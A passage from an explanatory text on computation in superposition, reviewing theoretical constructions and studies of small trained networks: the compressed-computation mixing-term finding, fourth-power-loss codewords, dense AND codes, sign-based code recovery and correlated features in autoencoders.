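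Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this minimum. It uses on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters, has a fixed number of layers, and makes no errors if at most two inputs are active. Its neuron count grows more slowly than the m^(2/3) of Hänni and colleagues' construction. For a million features, however, √m′ log₂ m′ is about 20,000, twice the value of m^(2/3), so we cannot tell from these formulas which construction is smaller at a particular size.

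Hänni and colleagues assign a codeword to each input and reuse it in every pair. Adler and Shavit instead assign a codeword to each AND and route both of the AND's inputs to the codeword's neurons, much as the additive name network can handle shared names by giving each athlete a codeword. This works well if no input takes part in more ANDs than the fourth root of m′, or about 31 when there are a million ANDs. They use other codes for inputs that exceed this limit. They report that later work found the same routing in small networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error.

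On the order of log m′ neurons can be enough to store m′ sparse features, so the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But in Adler and Shavit's setting, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. So an estimate of how many features fit into a layer's activations may greatly exceed the number the layer can compute.

The pairwise construction uses only a power of log m neurons, but this does not contradict the lower bound, because most of its parameters are in the input weights and the readout, which are not square matrices. The number of parameters is a better guide to capacity than the number of neurons. Similarly, *Circuits in superposition* concludes that how many small networks fit into a larger one depends on their total number of parameters. An August 2025 note on that post acknowledges errors in the mathematics but says they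 change the main conclusions little.

Adler and Shavit point out that their bound may be too strict when the order of the outputs doesn't matter. For example, 2,000 inputs form about two million pairs. Specifying which million of these the network computes takes about 2 million bits, and specifying their order takes another 18.5 million. The smaller figure could be more relevant inside a network, where the next layer may be able to adapt to any order.

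Their construction also needs many more neurons as inputs become less sparse. If v inputs can be active at once, the number of neurons grows by a factor of order v·2ᵛ·log m. The v·2ᵛ part is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten. If any number of inputs can be active, using even modestly fewer neurons in a single layer would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, as Ryan Williams pointed out to Adler and Shavit. According to this conjecture, no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection much faster than by comparing every pair.

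### Packing labels into the digits of weights

The bound on the number of neurons assumes that each weight holds a fixed number of bits. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, show what becomes possible without this limit. Their network memorises N points with arbitrary labels, using only about √N weights. The points must be some minimum distance apart. Leaving out logarithms, it works as follows:

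1. The network projects each point onto a line by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates. The weights keep all N positions on the line at least 2 apart.
2. The line is in about √N intervals with about √N points each. For each interval, the network's weights contain two long whole numbers. One lists the positions of the points in that interval, and the other lists their labels in the same order.
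3. Given an input, the network selects the two numbers for its interval. It then extracts the listed positions one at a time and compares them with the position of the input. When it finds a match, it outputs the label at the same place in the other list.

For example, suppose an interval contains points at 12, 35, 47 and 81 with the labels 3, 0, 7 and 2. In decimal digits, the points are encoded as the number 12354781 and the labels as 3072. For an input at 47, the network finds a match at the third position and outputs the third label, 7.

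The actual network uses binary digits, which it extracts by repeatedly applying a triangle-shaped function built from ReLUs. The function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each application stretches the number so that the next digit determines which side of the triangle the number falls on. This takes many layers, so the network is about √N layers deep but only twelve neurons wide.

The network has about √N weights with about √N bits each, so the weights still hold about N bits in total. Vardi and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of weights times the bits per weight must be at least N. For a million yes-or-no labels, this allows a million one-bit weights, 62,500 weights with 16 bits each, or 1,000 weights with 1,000 bits each. Using more than about √N bits per weight does not reduce the number of weights further.

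Vardi and colleagues note that such precise weights are hard to implement on real machines. They also leave open whether training can find a network that memorises N points with far fewer than N parameters. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) extends the theory to networks of other shapes. Under certain conditions, the product of width and depth only has to be of order √N. Ignoring constant factors, a million points might therefore take a width of 100 and a depth of 10, or a width of 10 and a depth of 100. This paper also leaves open whether gradient descent finds networks of this size.

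Memorising is an inefficient way to compute ANDs because, as Adler and Shavit point out, the network would have to store a separate answer for every allowed input. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 inputs with two active features and about 166 million with three. A network that computes the ANDs doesn't need an entry for each combination.

### Counting the bits for 64 names

The subtractive name network also projects its input onto a line and relies on precise weights, but it only checks whether the sum is zero, so it doesn't need to extract digits. If there are 64 athletes and no two share a first or last name, the network has 128 inputs.

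The additive network has 12 × 128 weights of one bit each, or 1,536 bits. The subtractive network has 2 × 128 weights of six bits each, which is also 1,536 bits. Six bits are enough for a score from 1 to 64, and the sign needs no extra bit because it depends only on the neuron and on whether the name is a first or a last name. The totals agree because both networks store a six-bit code twice for each of the 128 names. The additive network has two neurons for each bit, and the subtractive network repeats every score with the opposite sign.

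The task itself requires only about 296 bits, which is log₂(64!), because there are 64! ways to match 64 first names with 64 last names. Storing each code only once would reduce the 1,536 bits to 768. Since no two first names share a code, and no two last names do, 592 bits are enough to specify all the codes. Half of these only record which code each athlete has, which doesn't affect the verdict, and the other 296 specify the matching.

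The networks differ more in how they respond to noise. The table below shows the effect of changing each weight by a random amount, typically 1 percent of its size. The last column gives the typical resulting change for a real athlete, measured in the network's output or, for the subtractive method, in the sum of the two scores. All three networks still accept the name if the output changes by less than 0.5.

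| Encoding | Neurons | Input weights | Non-zero input weights | Bits per weight | Total bits | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 64 | 8,192 | 128 | 1 | 8,192 | 0.01 |
| Additive | 12 | 1,536 | 768 | 1 | 1,536 | 0.03 |
| Subtractive | 2 | 256 | 256 | 6 | 1,536 | up to 0.9 |

In the subtractive network, the largest scores are again the most vulnerable to noise. For the athlete with a score of 64, noise of 1 percent shifts each name's score by about 0.64, and the network would reject this athlete about half the time. Athletes with low scores would be safe. Centring the scores on zero would only halve the largest shift.

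Limited precision can also rule out the subtractive solution. Two neurons with one-bit input weights hold 256 bits, fewer than the 296 needed to specify an arbitrary matching. The few biases and output weights could supply the missing 40 bits only if they were precise. The additive network avoids this problem by using more neurons.

None of the three encodings is best by every measure. The subtractive network uses the fewest neurons but needs precise weights. The local encoding uses the most neurons but tolerates noise best and has the fewest non-zero weights, which is how Vardi and colleagues count parameters. The additive network is a reasonable compromise when both neurons and precision are limited. This may be the more common situation in large language models, which often run with weights of 16 bits or fewer, so there is some reason to expect shared codewords there. But training reduces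 errors on examples and does not directly minimise neurons or bits, so only evidence from trained networks can show which encoding they use.

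## A trained network whose apparent superposition had another cause

In 2025, an unintended term in the training target made a network with 50 hidden neurons seem to have learned to compute 100 functions in superposition without a designer's help. The term let the network reach a lower loss, the measure of error that training minimises, than 50 neurons should reach by handling one function each. In 2026, training with a different loss led 50 neurons to another solution, which probably does compute in superposition.

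### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test parameter decomposition, a method of splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network takes 100 features as input. Each feature has a 1 percent chance of being active, with a value x between −1 and 1, and is otherwise 0. The correct output for each feature is x + ReLU(x).

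The network computes its output in three steps:

1. A fixed random matrix gives each feature a direction of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the active features add up to one vector.
2. The 50 ReLU neurons read this vector and add their own results to it. The path that carries the original vector past the neurons is the residual connection.
3. The network reads out each feature from the total along that feature's direction.

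The residual connection already supplies roughly x, so the neurons mainly have to supply ReLU(x) for each of the 100 features.

The naive solution uses each neuron to compute ReLU exactly for one feature and ignores the other 50 features. For an ignored feature, the error is ReLU(x), which is zero for the negative half of the values. For the positive half, the squared error is x², which averages 1/3, so the average over all values is 1/6, or 0.1667. Since the solution ignores half of the features, its loss per active feature is half of that, or 0.0833.

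The trained network reached about 0.06 and didn't favour any features. When Braun and colleagues varied one input at a time, all 100 features responded in nearly the same way, and several neurons contributed to each. But the responses were too weak. In their example, the network produced about 1.6 for an input of 1, where the correct output is 2.

Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation to avoid confusion, and did not claim that it was computation in superposition. They suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but their experiments on this point were inconclusive.

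### How the residual connection changed the task

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2025) traced the low loss to the residual connection. The analysis first appeared as a forum post in June 2025. Stefan Heimersheim worked on both the analysis and the original network.

Let E be the fixed matrix whose columns are the 100 feature directions, and let N(x) be what the neurons contribute to the 100 outputs. The network's output is then

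EᵀEx + N(x)

Training compares this with x + ReLU(x). Moving the residual term to the other side shows what the neurons have to produce:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + x − EᵀEx = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list of numbers unchanged. If the feature directions were perpendicular, EᵀE would equal I and M would be zero. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for 100 perpendicular directions, but these directions are random, so they overlap slightly. The off-diagonal entries of M are these overlaps with the sign reversed, and their typical size is 1/√1000, or about 0.03.

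Suppose the directions of features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.03, and only feature 1 is active, at a value of 1. The residual connection contributes 1 to the first output, as it should, but it also contributes 0.03 to the second output, which should be 0. The neurons therefore have to add 1 to the first output and −0.03 to the second. M contains the corrections like this −0.03 for every pair of features, and Bhagat and colleagues call it the mixing matrix.

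To confirm the derivation, they removed the embedding and the residual connection and trained a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target ReLU(x) + Mx. The simpler network reproduced the original results.

The loss of 0.0833 is for a different task, in which the target is ReLU(x) alone. On the actual target, a naive solution that ignores the mixing term would have a loss of about 0.116. Each active feature affects 99 other outputs, with a typical squared correction of 0.001·x² on each, which adds about 0.033 to the loss. Bhagat and colleagues use 0.0833 only for comparison and do not work out how best to adapt the naive solution to the mixing term.

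This makes the low loss more puzzling. The neurons had more to compute than intended, but the loss was still below that of the naive solution to the simpler task.

### Removing and scaling the mixing term

If the network computed 100 ReLU functions in superposition, it should also beat the naive solution when ReLU(x) is the whole target. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by setting M to zero and retraining. On sparse inputs, the network no longer beat the naive solution's loss of 0.0833.

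They then replaced M with random numbers and varied their typical size, σ, from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as σ increased to about 0.03, then rose at larger values. When the random numbers were symmetric, so that feature 1 affected feature 2 as much as feature 2 affected feature 1, the results matched the original network's almost exactly. The advantage therefore requires mixing of a suitable strength, but nothing else about the embedding seems to matter much.

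The original network happened to be close to the best strength. Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive solution at that width, and smaller widths caused more interference. That width also set the typical size of the entries in M to about 0.03.

Another possible explanation was that the mixing had only helped training find a superposition solution, which would then work without it. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with the mixing term and continued its training on clean labels, with M set to zero. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level, so the network had not found a solution to the ReLU task that worked without the mixing.

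They also explained the confusing results on sparsity. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at the sparsity on which they had trained it. When Bhagat and colleagues evaluated networks at other levels too, they found two kinds of solution:

- If each feature was active on less than about 5 percent of training inputs, training produced the compressed-computation solution, which did worse on denser inputs.
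- If each feature was active on more than about 20 percent, training mostly gave one neuron to each of 50 features. These networks also beat 0.0833 on dense inputs, but a constant offset in the outputs of the ignored features accounts for this.

The compressed-computation network depends on sparsity, although its advantage comes from the mixing term. Dependence on sparsity is a sign of computation in superposition, but it can have other causes.

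### Fifty directions out of a hundred

The trained network's weights are also evidence of M's role. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. About half of M's 100 eigenvalues are positive. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions the neurons read from and write to lie mostly in the space spanned by the 50 eigenvectors with the highest eigenvalues. Multiplying the input weights by the output weights, without the ReLU, gives a matrix that preserves about 50 directions and strongly weakens the rest.

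Bhagat and colleagues do not derive the loss from this pattern, but a simplified calculation suggests why the pattern helps. Suppose only one feature is active and its value x is positive. The neurons have no biases, so doubling x doubles every output. The response to each feature is a fixed list of 100 numbers multiplied by x, and the 100 lists form a square matrix. Because the signal passes through only 50 neurons, this matrix can preserve at most 50 independent directions.

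On clean labels, the matrix should equal the identity, in which all directions count equally. The network loses 50 directions whichever ones it keeps, and this alone adds 0.0833 to the loss. If the loss is the squared error, no choice of weights can therefore do better than the naive solution on these inputs.

The mixing term makes some directions matter more than others. For a positive input, the target is now (I + M)x, which is larger along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and smaller along the others. The network can keep the 50 directions that matter most and drop the other 50. For a negative input, the target is only Mx. If the neurons output nothing, all of Mx remains as error.

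For a random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, the two errors add up to about 0.065, close to the trained network's 0.06. The same calculation predicts that the neurons add about 0.63 to the output of a feature with the value 1, and in Braun and colleagues' example they added about 0.6. It also predicts that, for a symmetric M, the loss is lowest when the mixing strength σ is about 0.028, because the benefit on positive inputs grows in proportion to σ while the harm grows with σ².

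These figures are estimates, because the calculation assumes that the neurons can preserve any 50 directions for positive inputs while producing nothing for negative ones. This requires input weights that are never negative, and such weights may not be able to select exactly the best directions. The calculation also leaves out inputs with several active features.

Bhagat and colleagues observed that most input weights were non-negative, and they used this to build a network by hand. They approximated M as a product of two smaller matrices and used the one with no negative entries for the input weights. Without any training, this network had a loss below the naive loss for a range of mixing strengths. But its loss was higher than the trained network's, and its weights were less sparse. They therefore do not consider the trained network fully explained, which is one reason their title includes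 "probably".

### Why the exponent of the loss matters

Without the mixing term, the task still seemed suitable for studying computation in superposition. Lucius Bushnaq, who had worked on the original network, suggested a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, published in July 2026. They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained 50 neurons to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of its square.

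The naive solution makes a few large errors, while a network that shares neurons makes many small ones. The table compares the naive solution with an idealised network when one feature is active with the value 1. The idealised network treats all features alike and spreads its interference evenly over the other 99 outputs. The figures for the naive solution are averages over the features it computes and those it ignores.

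| Solution | Error in the active feature | Error in each other output | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared, output 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Shared, output 0.82 | 0.18 | about 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.006 |

Sharing neurons is at best as good as the naive solution when measured by squared error. Features that are active at once also interfere inside the shared neurons, which favours the naive solution. The shared solution is far better when errors are raised to the fourth power, because an error of 0.08 then adds almost nothing to the loss compared with an error of 1. The last row shows the output strength that minimises the sum of fourth powers in this idealised case.

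The trained networks behaved as this comparison suggests. With squared error, training produced the naive solution, which computed half of the features well and ignored the rest. With fourth-power error, the network computed all 100 features about equally well, but it made every output too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of the correct 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, because weakening the active feature's output also reduces the unwanted signal in the others.

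They tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and each led to a shared solution, so the result does not depend on using 4. To compare the solutions, they divided the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio is 1 when a network has no error on half of the features and equal errors on the other half. It was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with the higher exponents.

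A network trained on squared error can still use superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained their absolute-value network this way, and it shared neurons between features. But its output ReLU could remove negative interference, and the compressed-computation network has nothing after its readout that could do this.

Comparing a loss with a baseline can therefore mislead in both directions. Braun and colleagues' network had a squared error below 0.0833 because of the mixing term. The network trained with the fourth power cannot have a squared error below 0.0833 on inputs with one active feature, yet it is the better candidate for computation in superposition. Its fourth-power loss is about 28 times lower than the naive solution's, and about 26 times lower than that of a naive solution with the best constant offset. Without the mixing term, sharing neurons is the obvious explanation for this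 gap, but the weights provide more direct evidence.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

The trained network's input weights fall into two separate groups. Most are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. Each feature's codeword is the set of neurons with positive weights for that feature. Codewords have five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

These weights are enough to separate positive from negative inputs. If a feature has the value 1, each neuron in its codeword outputs about 0.34, and ReLU sets the others to zero. If it has the value −1, the signs are reversed, so the codeword neurons output zero and the others output only about 0.02 each.

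Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the later weights identify a feature by which neurons are active or by how active they are. Suppose feature A activates neurons 1, 8, 15, 22 and 40, and feature B activates neurons 2, 8, 19, 30 and 41. The codeword swap test takes the five output values that A produces, places them on B's five neurons and sets all other neurons to zero. If the later weights identified features by the exact values, the network should still output A, or at least not reliably output B.

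They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. The highest output always belonged to the feature whose neurons they had used. The network therefore identifies a feature by which neurons are active. A low-dimensional encoding, which identifies a feature by the size of an activation, would fail this test.

The output weights nearly reverse the input weights. The pseudoinverse of a matrix undoes its effect as well as a linear map can, and a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the trained output weights (1 would mean they are proportional). Because most codewords also overlap little, the network reads each feature mainly from the neurons in its own codeword.

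Unlike with the eight athletes, whether these features are in superposition doesn't depend on how we describe them, because the task itself specifies 100 independent values and 100 separate outputs. The network handles all of them with 50 neurons. The codewords also resemble the random sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues, though their theory concerns yes-or-no features and this network computes with continuous ones.

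### Rebuilding the network from three numbers

If this description is right, a network built from it should perform about as well as the trained one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept only the list of neurons in each codeword and rebuilt all the weights from three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse that reads out the result. With the best values of these numbers, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 56 times for a network with random weights.

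The experimenters then replaced the codewords too. Codewords chosen at random gave a loss 1.90 times the trained network's. This ratio fell to 1.67 when every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords. They also made small random exchanges between codewords and kept those that did not increase the overlaps. This reduced the ratio to 1.12 for codewords of five neurons, slightly better than the simplified network with the trained codewords. The loss therefore depends mainly on whether the code spreads features evenly over the neurons and keeps overlaps small, and little on which neurons represent each feature.

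A low loss in a hand-designed network shows that the design can solve the task but does not prove that the trained network works the same way. Here the design came from the trained weights, and the swap test supports it separately. In the same kind of comparison in Bhagat and colleagues' study, the network built from M had a higher loss than the trained network and visibly different weights.

A smaller gap remains here too. The next table shows how much it shrinks when training or fitting sets more of the weights.

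| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Designed codewords, uniform values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, uniform values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, uniform values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Trained codewords, individually fitted values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained with a pseudoinverse readout | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
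| Trained freely | Trained freely | 1.00 |

Part of the gap comes from differences among the input weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, presumably because they would otherwise cause more interference. The number of codewords a neuron belongs to accounts for about 67 percent of the variation in these weights. But the best weights still vary nearly as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not know why. They also can't fully explain how the trained output weights improve on a pseudoinverse.

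They checked that simplifying the network had not caused the result. When they restored the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, still without the residual connection, the codewords had the same lengths, and the swap test succeeded for 99.9 percent of pairs. With an embedding in only 50 dimensions, the error was less evenly spread across features, with a ratio of 0.20 instead of 0.03. In a network ten times as large, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the ratio was 0.06. For the last two networks, they measured only this ratio and not the codewords, so the evidence for the same mechanism is weaker.

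Heimersheim is an author of all three papers on this model, so results from other researchers are more valuable. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks, varying the loss, the number of neurons, the number of features per neuron and the sparsity. They measured how much interference remains under the best linear readout and compared it with the theoretical minimum for the same numbers of features and neurons. With the fourth-power loss, interference was 0.02 percent above the minimum. With squared error, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum, as one might expect if the networks barely represent some features.

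Borobia and colleagues also found that random codes come within 0.05 percent of the minimum, so low interference is not evidence that training has found an especially clever arrangement. One of the hand-designed codes worked as well as the trained codewords when both used uniform weights, which suggests the same thing.

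## Other codes that small trained networks have learned

The network trained on fourth-power error learned sparse codewords, but networks trained on other tasks have learned different codes. In one code, every neuron contributes to every output. In another, features that often occur together help to reconstruct each other. Researchers describe all of these as superposition or something close to it, but detecting each one would require looking for a different pattern in the weights.

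### An AND that uses every neuron

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, the task for which Hänni and colleagues had designed their sparse construction. The standard network had 1,000 ReLU neurons and 100 yes-or-no inputs, exactly three of which were active at a time. A linear readout had to produce the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. Each input had its own number, so the only shortage was of neurons, which were fewer than the pairs.

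With three active inputs, only 3 of the 4,950 ANDs are true. Another 291 pairs have one active input, and the remaining 4,656 have none. A network that always output 0 would be almost always right. To discourage that solution, Newgas weighted the loss so that the three cases counted equally.

Each trained neuron had a sizeable weight from each of the 100 inputs, whereas neurons in the sparse construction read only a small subset. The trained weights took only two values, one positive (typically 0.1, for about three quarters of the inputs) and one negative (typically −0.25, for the rest). There was no visible pattern in which inputs got which value.

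To see how the network computes the AND of inputs a and b, we can sort its neurons into four groups by their weights from these two inputs. The table gives the output of a neuron in each group, assuming a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs.

| Weight from a | Weight from b | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
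| 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout adds the average outputs of the top and bottom groups, subtracts those of the two middle groups and multiplies the result by 4. If only a is active, this gives 4 × (0.15 + 0 − 0.15 − 0) = 0. If both are active, it gives 4 × 0.25 = 1. Without ReLU, the four averages would cancel in every case, so the AND comes entirely from ReLU setting negative sums to zero.

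The third active input raises the output of some neurons and lowers that of others. The readout reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons, though the smallest group has only about 60. For a different pair of inputs, the same neurons fall into different groups. Different readout weights can extract other functions from the same activations, such as whether exactly one of the two inputs is active.

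Newgas gives two reasons why training produces the dense code instead of the sparse one, the first of which is noise. With s active inputs, m inputs in total and d neurons, the variance of a readout is of order s²/d in the dense code and s/(√d log²m) in the sparse code. A dense neuron picks up more noise, but the readout can average over all the neurons instead of a few. The dense code is therefore less noisy if s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. These estimates leave out constant factors and rest on approximations that Newgas did not prove. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, √d/log²m is only about 1.5, which is less than the three active inputs, so the growth rates alone do not explain the result at this size.

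The other reason is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights during training. A readout weight of 1 from a single neuron adds 1 to this sum, while a hundred weights of 0.01 add 0.01 in total. Weight decay therefore favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Newgas trained with weight decay but did not vary its strength to test this explanation.

Networks of almost every size used the same circuit and the same type of code, with more noise when there were fewer neurons. Even a network with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair of inputs its own neuron, spread each AND over all of them. Shared neurons therefore don't prove that a network had too few neurons to avoid sharing.

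Sparsity mattered more, and the code began to break down when about ten inputs were active, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks output 0.4 for each active input in a pair, which gives 0.8 for a true AND and 0.4 when only one input is active. In others, the input weights stayed at their random starting values and the network relied on the readout.

Random input weights also work reasonably well on sparse inputs. When Newgas froze them and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern, as expected from Hänni and colleagues' proof for random weights. The learned two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor compared with random ones, so much of the separation of the ANDs happens in the readout, which has about ten million weights. Newgas also doubts that such a clean two-valued pattern occurs outside toy models.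 The experiment is good evidence that a network can spread a computation over all its neurons, but weaker evidence that training has to discover a special code to do so.

### Binary codes and the signs of weights

Gibson (2026) trained a one-layer ReLU network to detect which of its inputs are active. The inputs are sparse and can take any value in a range, but the correct output for an active input is always the same number. Like the network trained on fourth-power error, this network learned binary codes. It did so even though it has to discard the size of an input, which the other network has to preserve, so binary codewords do not seem to depend on that part of the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that both studies left nearly the same details unexplained, such as the unequal weights within a codeword.

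For some networks, the signs of the weights are enough to identify the code. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained networks to evaluate logical formulas such as "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)". Each AND is a clause. Their hypothesis, called feature channel coding, is that each feature's code is the set of neurons its weights activate. The inputs of a clause share a code, so they activate the same neurons. Adler and Shavit's hand-built network routes inputs in the same way.

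Three neurons are enough to evaluate the formula above. Each has a bias of −1 and weights of 1 or −1, with these signs:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | + | + | − |
| c and d | + | − | + |
| e and f | − | + | + |

If a and b are active, neurons 1 and 2 each output 1, and the total is 2. If a and c are active, only neuron 1 outputs 1, and the total is 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the network gives the correct answer for all 64 possible inputs. Someone with only the weights could recover the formula by grouping the inputs with the same signs.

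Trained networks are less tidy. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit work through an example with eight clauses, distinguishing neurons that provide evidence for a clause (positive witnesses) from neurons that provide evidence against it (negative witnesses). This resembles the mixture of votes in Rick and Kyle's trained name network. The researchers checked that the codes were not a coincidence by comparing counts of sign patterns in the trained weights with counts in random weights. They could also recover formulas from the weights without running the network.

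Errors appeared once the number of clauses reached the number of neurons, so these networks show no sign of approaching the theoretical limit, which grows almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons.

The method has worked only on small networks with one hidden layer and at most four outputs. Deeper layers remain unsolved, partly because their inputs are neurons shared by several features, so a single weight no longer belongs to a single feature.

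The signs of the weights also reveal little about a low-dimensional encoding. In the subtractive name network, they separate first names from last names but do not show which first and last names belong together, because that information is in the sizes of the weights.

### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can be useful when features are correlated. In all the networks described so far, interference is an error that the network has to filter out or average away.

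Suppose the words "December" and "Christmas" always appear together, and a network stores both in one dimension with a weight of 0.71 each. When they are present, the activation is 1.41, and the readout for each word is 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1, the correct value. Half of each readout comes from the other word, a contribution that Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. The arrangement fails if the words can appear separately, because "December" alone would produce a readout of 0.5 for both.

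To study this with realistic correlations, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The word list excluded words such as prepositions. The network had the same form as Elhage and colleagues' toy model, ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The experiment therefore examines how a network stores features, not how it computes with them, but the features are known and occur together as they do in real text.

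Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition by the decoder they require:

- In linear superposition, a linear decoder can recover the feature to a given accuracy, although its direction overlaps with others.
- In non-linear superposition, only a non-linear decoder can do so. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions is an example, because it depends on ReLU to remove interference.

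Linear superposition is possible because correlated features do not vary independently. For example, one number is enough to describe both "December" and "Christmas".

### The cost in weights

Prieto and colleagues write d for the number of features and m for the number of dimensions, the reverse of Newgas's notation. They compare two solutions by the sum of their squared weights.

If the network relies on ReLU to filter out interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1 to be reconstructed at full strength. The squared weights for d features then add up to about d.

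If the network relies on correlations, it can project the data onto their principal components, the m directions in which the data vary most. The matrix P = WᵀW then has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The sum of the squared weights equals the sum of these eigenvalues, which is m. In the example with two words and one dimension, the sum is 1, whereas giving each word its own direction of length 1 would make it 2. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sum is 200, compared with about 10,000 if each word had its own direction.

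Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours the solution that uses correlations, especially when m is much smaller than d. But the projection is accurate only if a few directions capture most of the variation in the data. A network can also reduce its weights by ignoring rare words. The argument therefore explains why weight decay favours using correlations, but Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say exactly when a network will learn each solution.

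They tested the effect of width on 12 artificial features arranged in a circle like the months, with neighbours often active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in six opposite pairs, which need at least six dimensions, and used ReLU to remove the negative interference. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own perpendicular direction. When they arranged the correlations in a figure of eight or on a sphere, networks with two or three dimensions again had nearly the same pattern of overlaps as linear ones.

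### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

The names of the months form a similar circle in real text, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the 12 months formed a circle when projected onto their two main components. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. No two of their directions were perpendicular, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition.

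"Christmas" lies near the months in which it tends to appear. "December" raises the readout for "Christmas" when both are present. When all the months are present, their contributions almost cancel, so they do not produce a false readout for "Christmas". But when "Christmas" is the only word present, its readout is about 0.2 instead of 1.

Words related to the Beatles depend even more on context. The network barely reconstructs "Beatles" and the band members' surnames on their own, but in real samples their R² is above 0.5. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of validation samples that contained "Beatles". When similar words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. The same feature can therefore benefit from constructive interference and also need non-linear filtering.

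The two kinds of superposition also coexisted across the vocabulary. In one network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition, at an R² threshold of 0.5. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group, presumably mostly because the network reconstructed those words too poorly.

At a width of 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which also preserved them over a wider range of sizes. This evidence is less precise than the decoder test because it comes from two-dimensional maps of the word directions, which can distort distances. The arrangement also changed at different widths for different words. The months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals still had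 an ordered structure.

Words can cluster by meaning even when the network represents them inaccurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 still appeared near related words. For example, the network can place a rare medical term among other medical terms without reliably representing whether that term was in the text.

### A map without superposition

Geometric structure can also arise without correlations between features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state the relative position of two American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. The network learned a vector for each of 1,000 cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than another. A linear probe could still predict the cities' coordinates from their vectors, with an average R² of 0.98 on cities held out from the probe's training.

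This is a low-dimensional encoding. Prieto and colleagues call the coordinates value-coding features, unlike presence-coding features, which record whether something is there. To test whether the network used the coordinates, they removed everything else from the city vectors, and accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 93.2 percent. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22.4 percent. The map therefore reflects numbers that the network uses in its calculation, unlike the circle of months, which reflects which words occur together.

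### Conditions and codes

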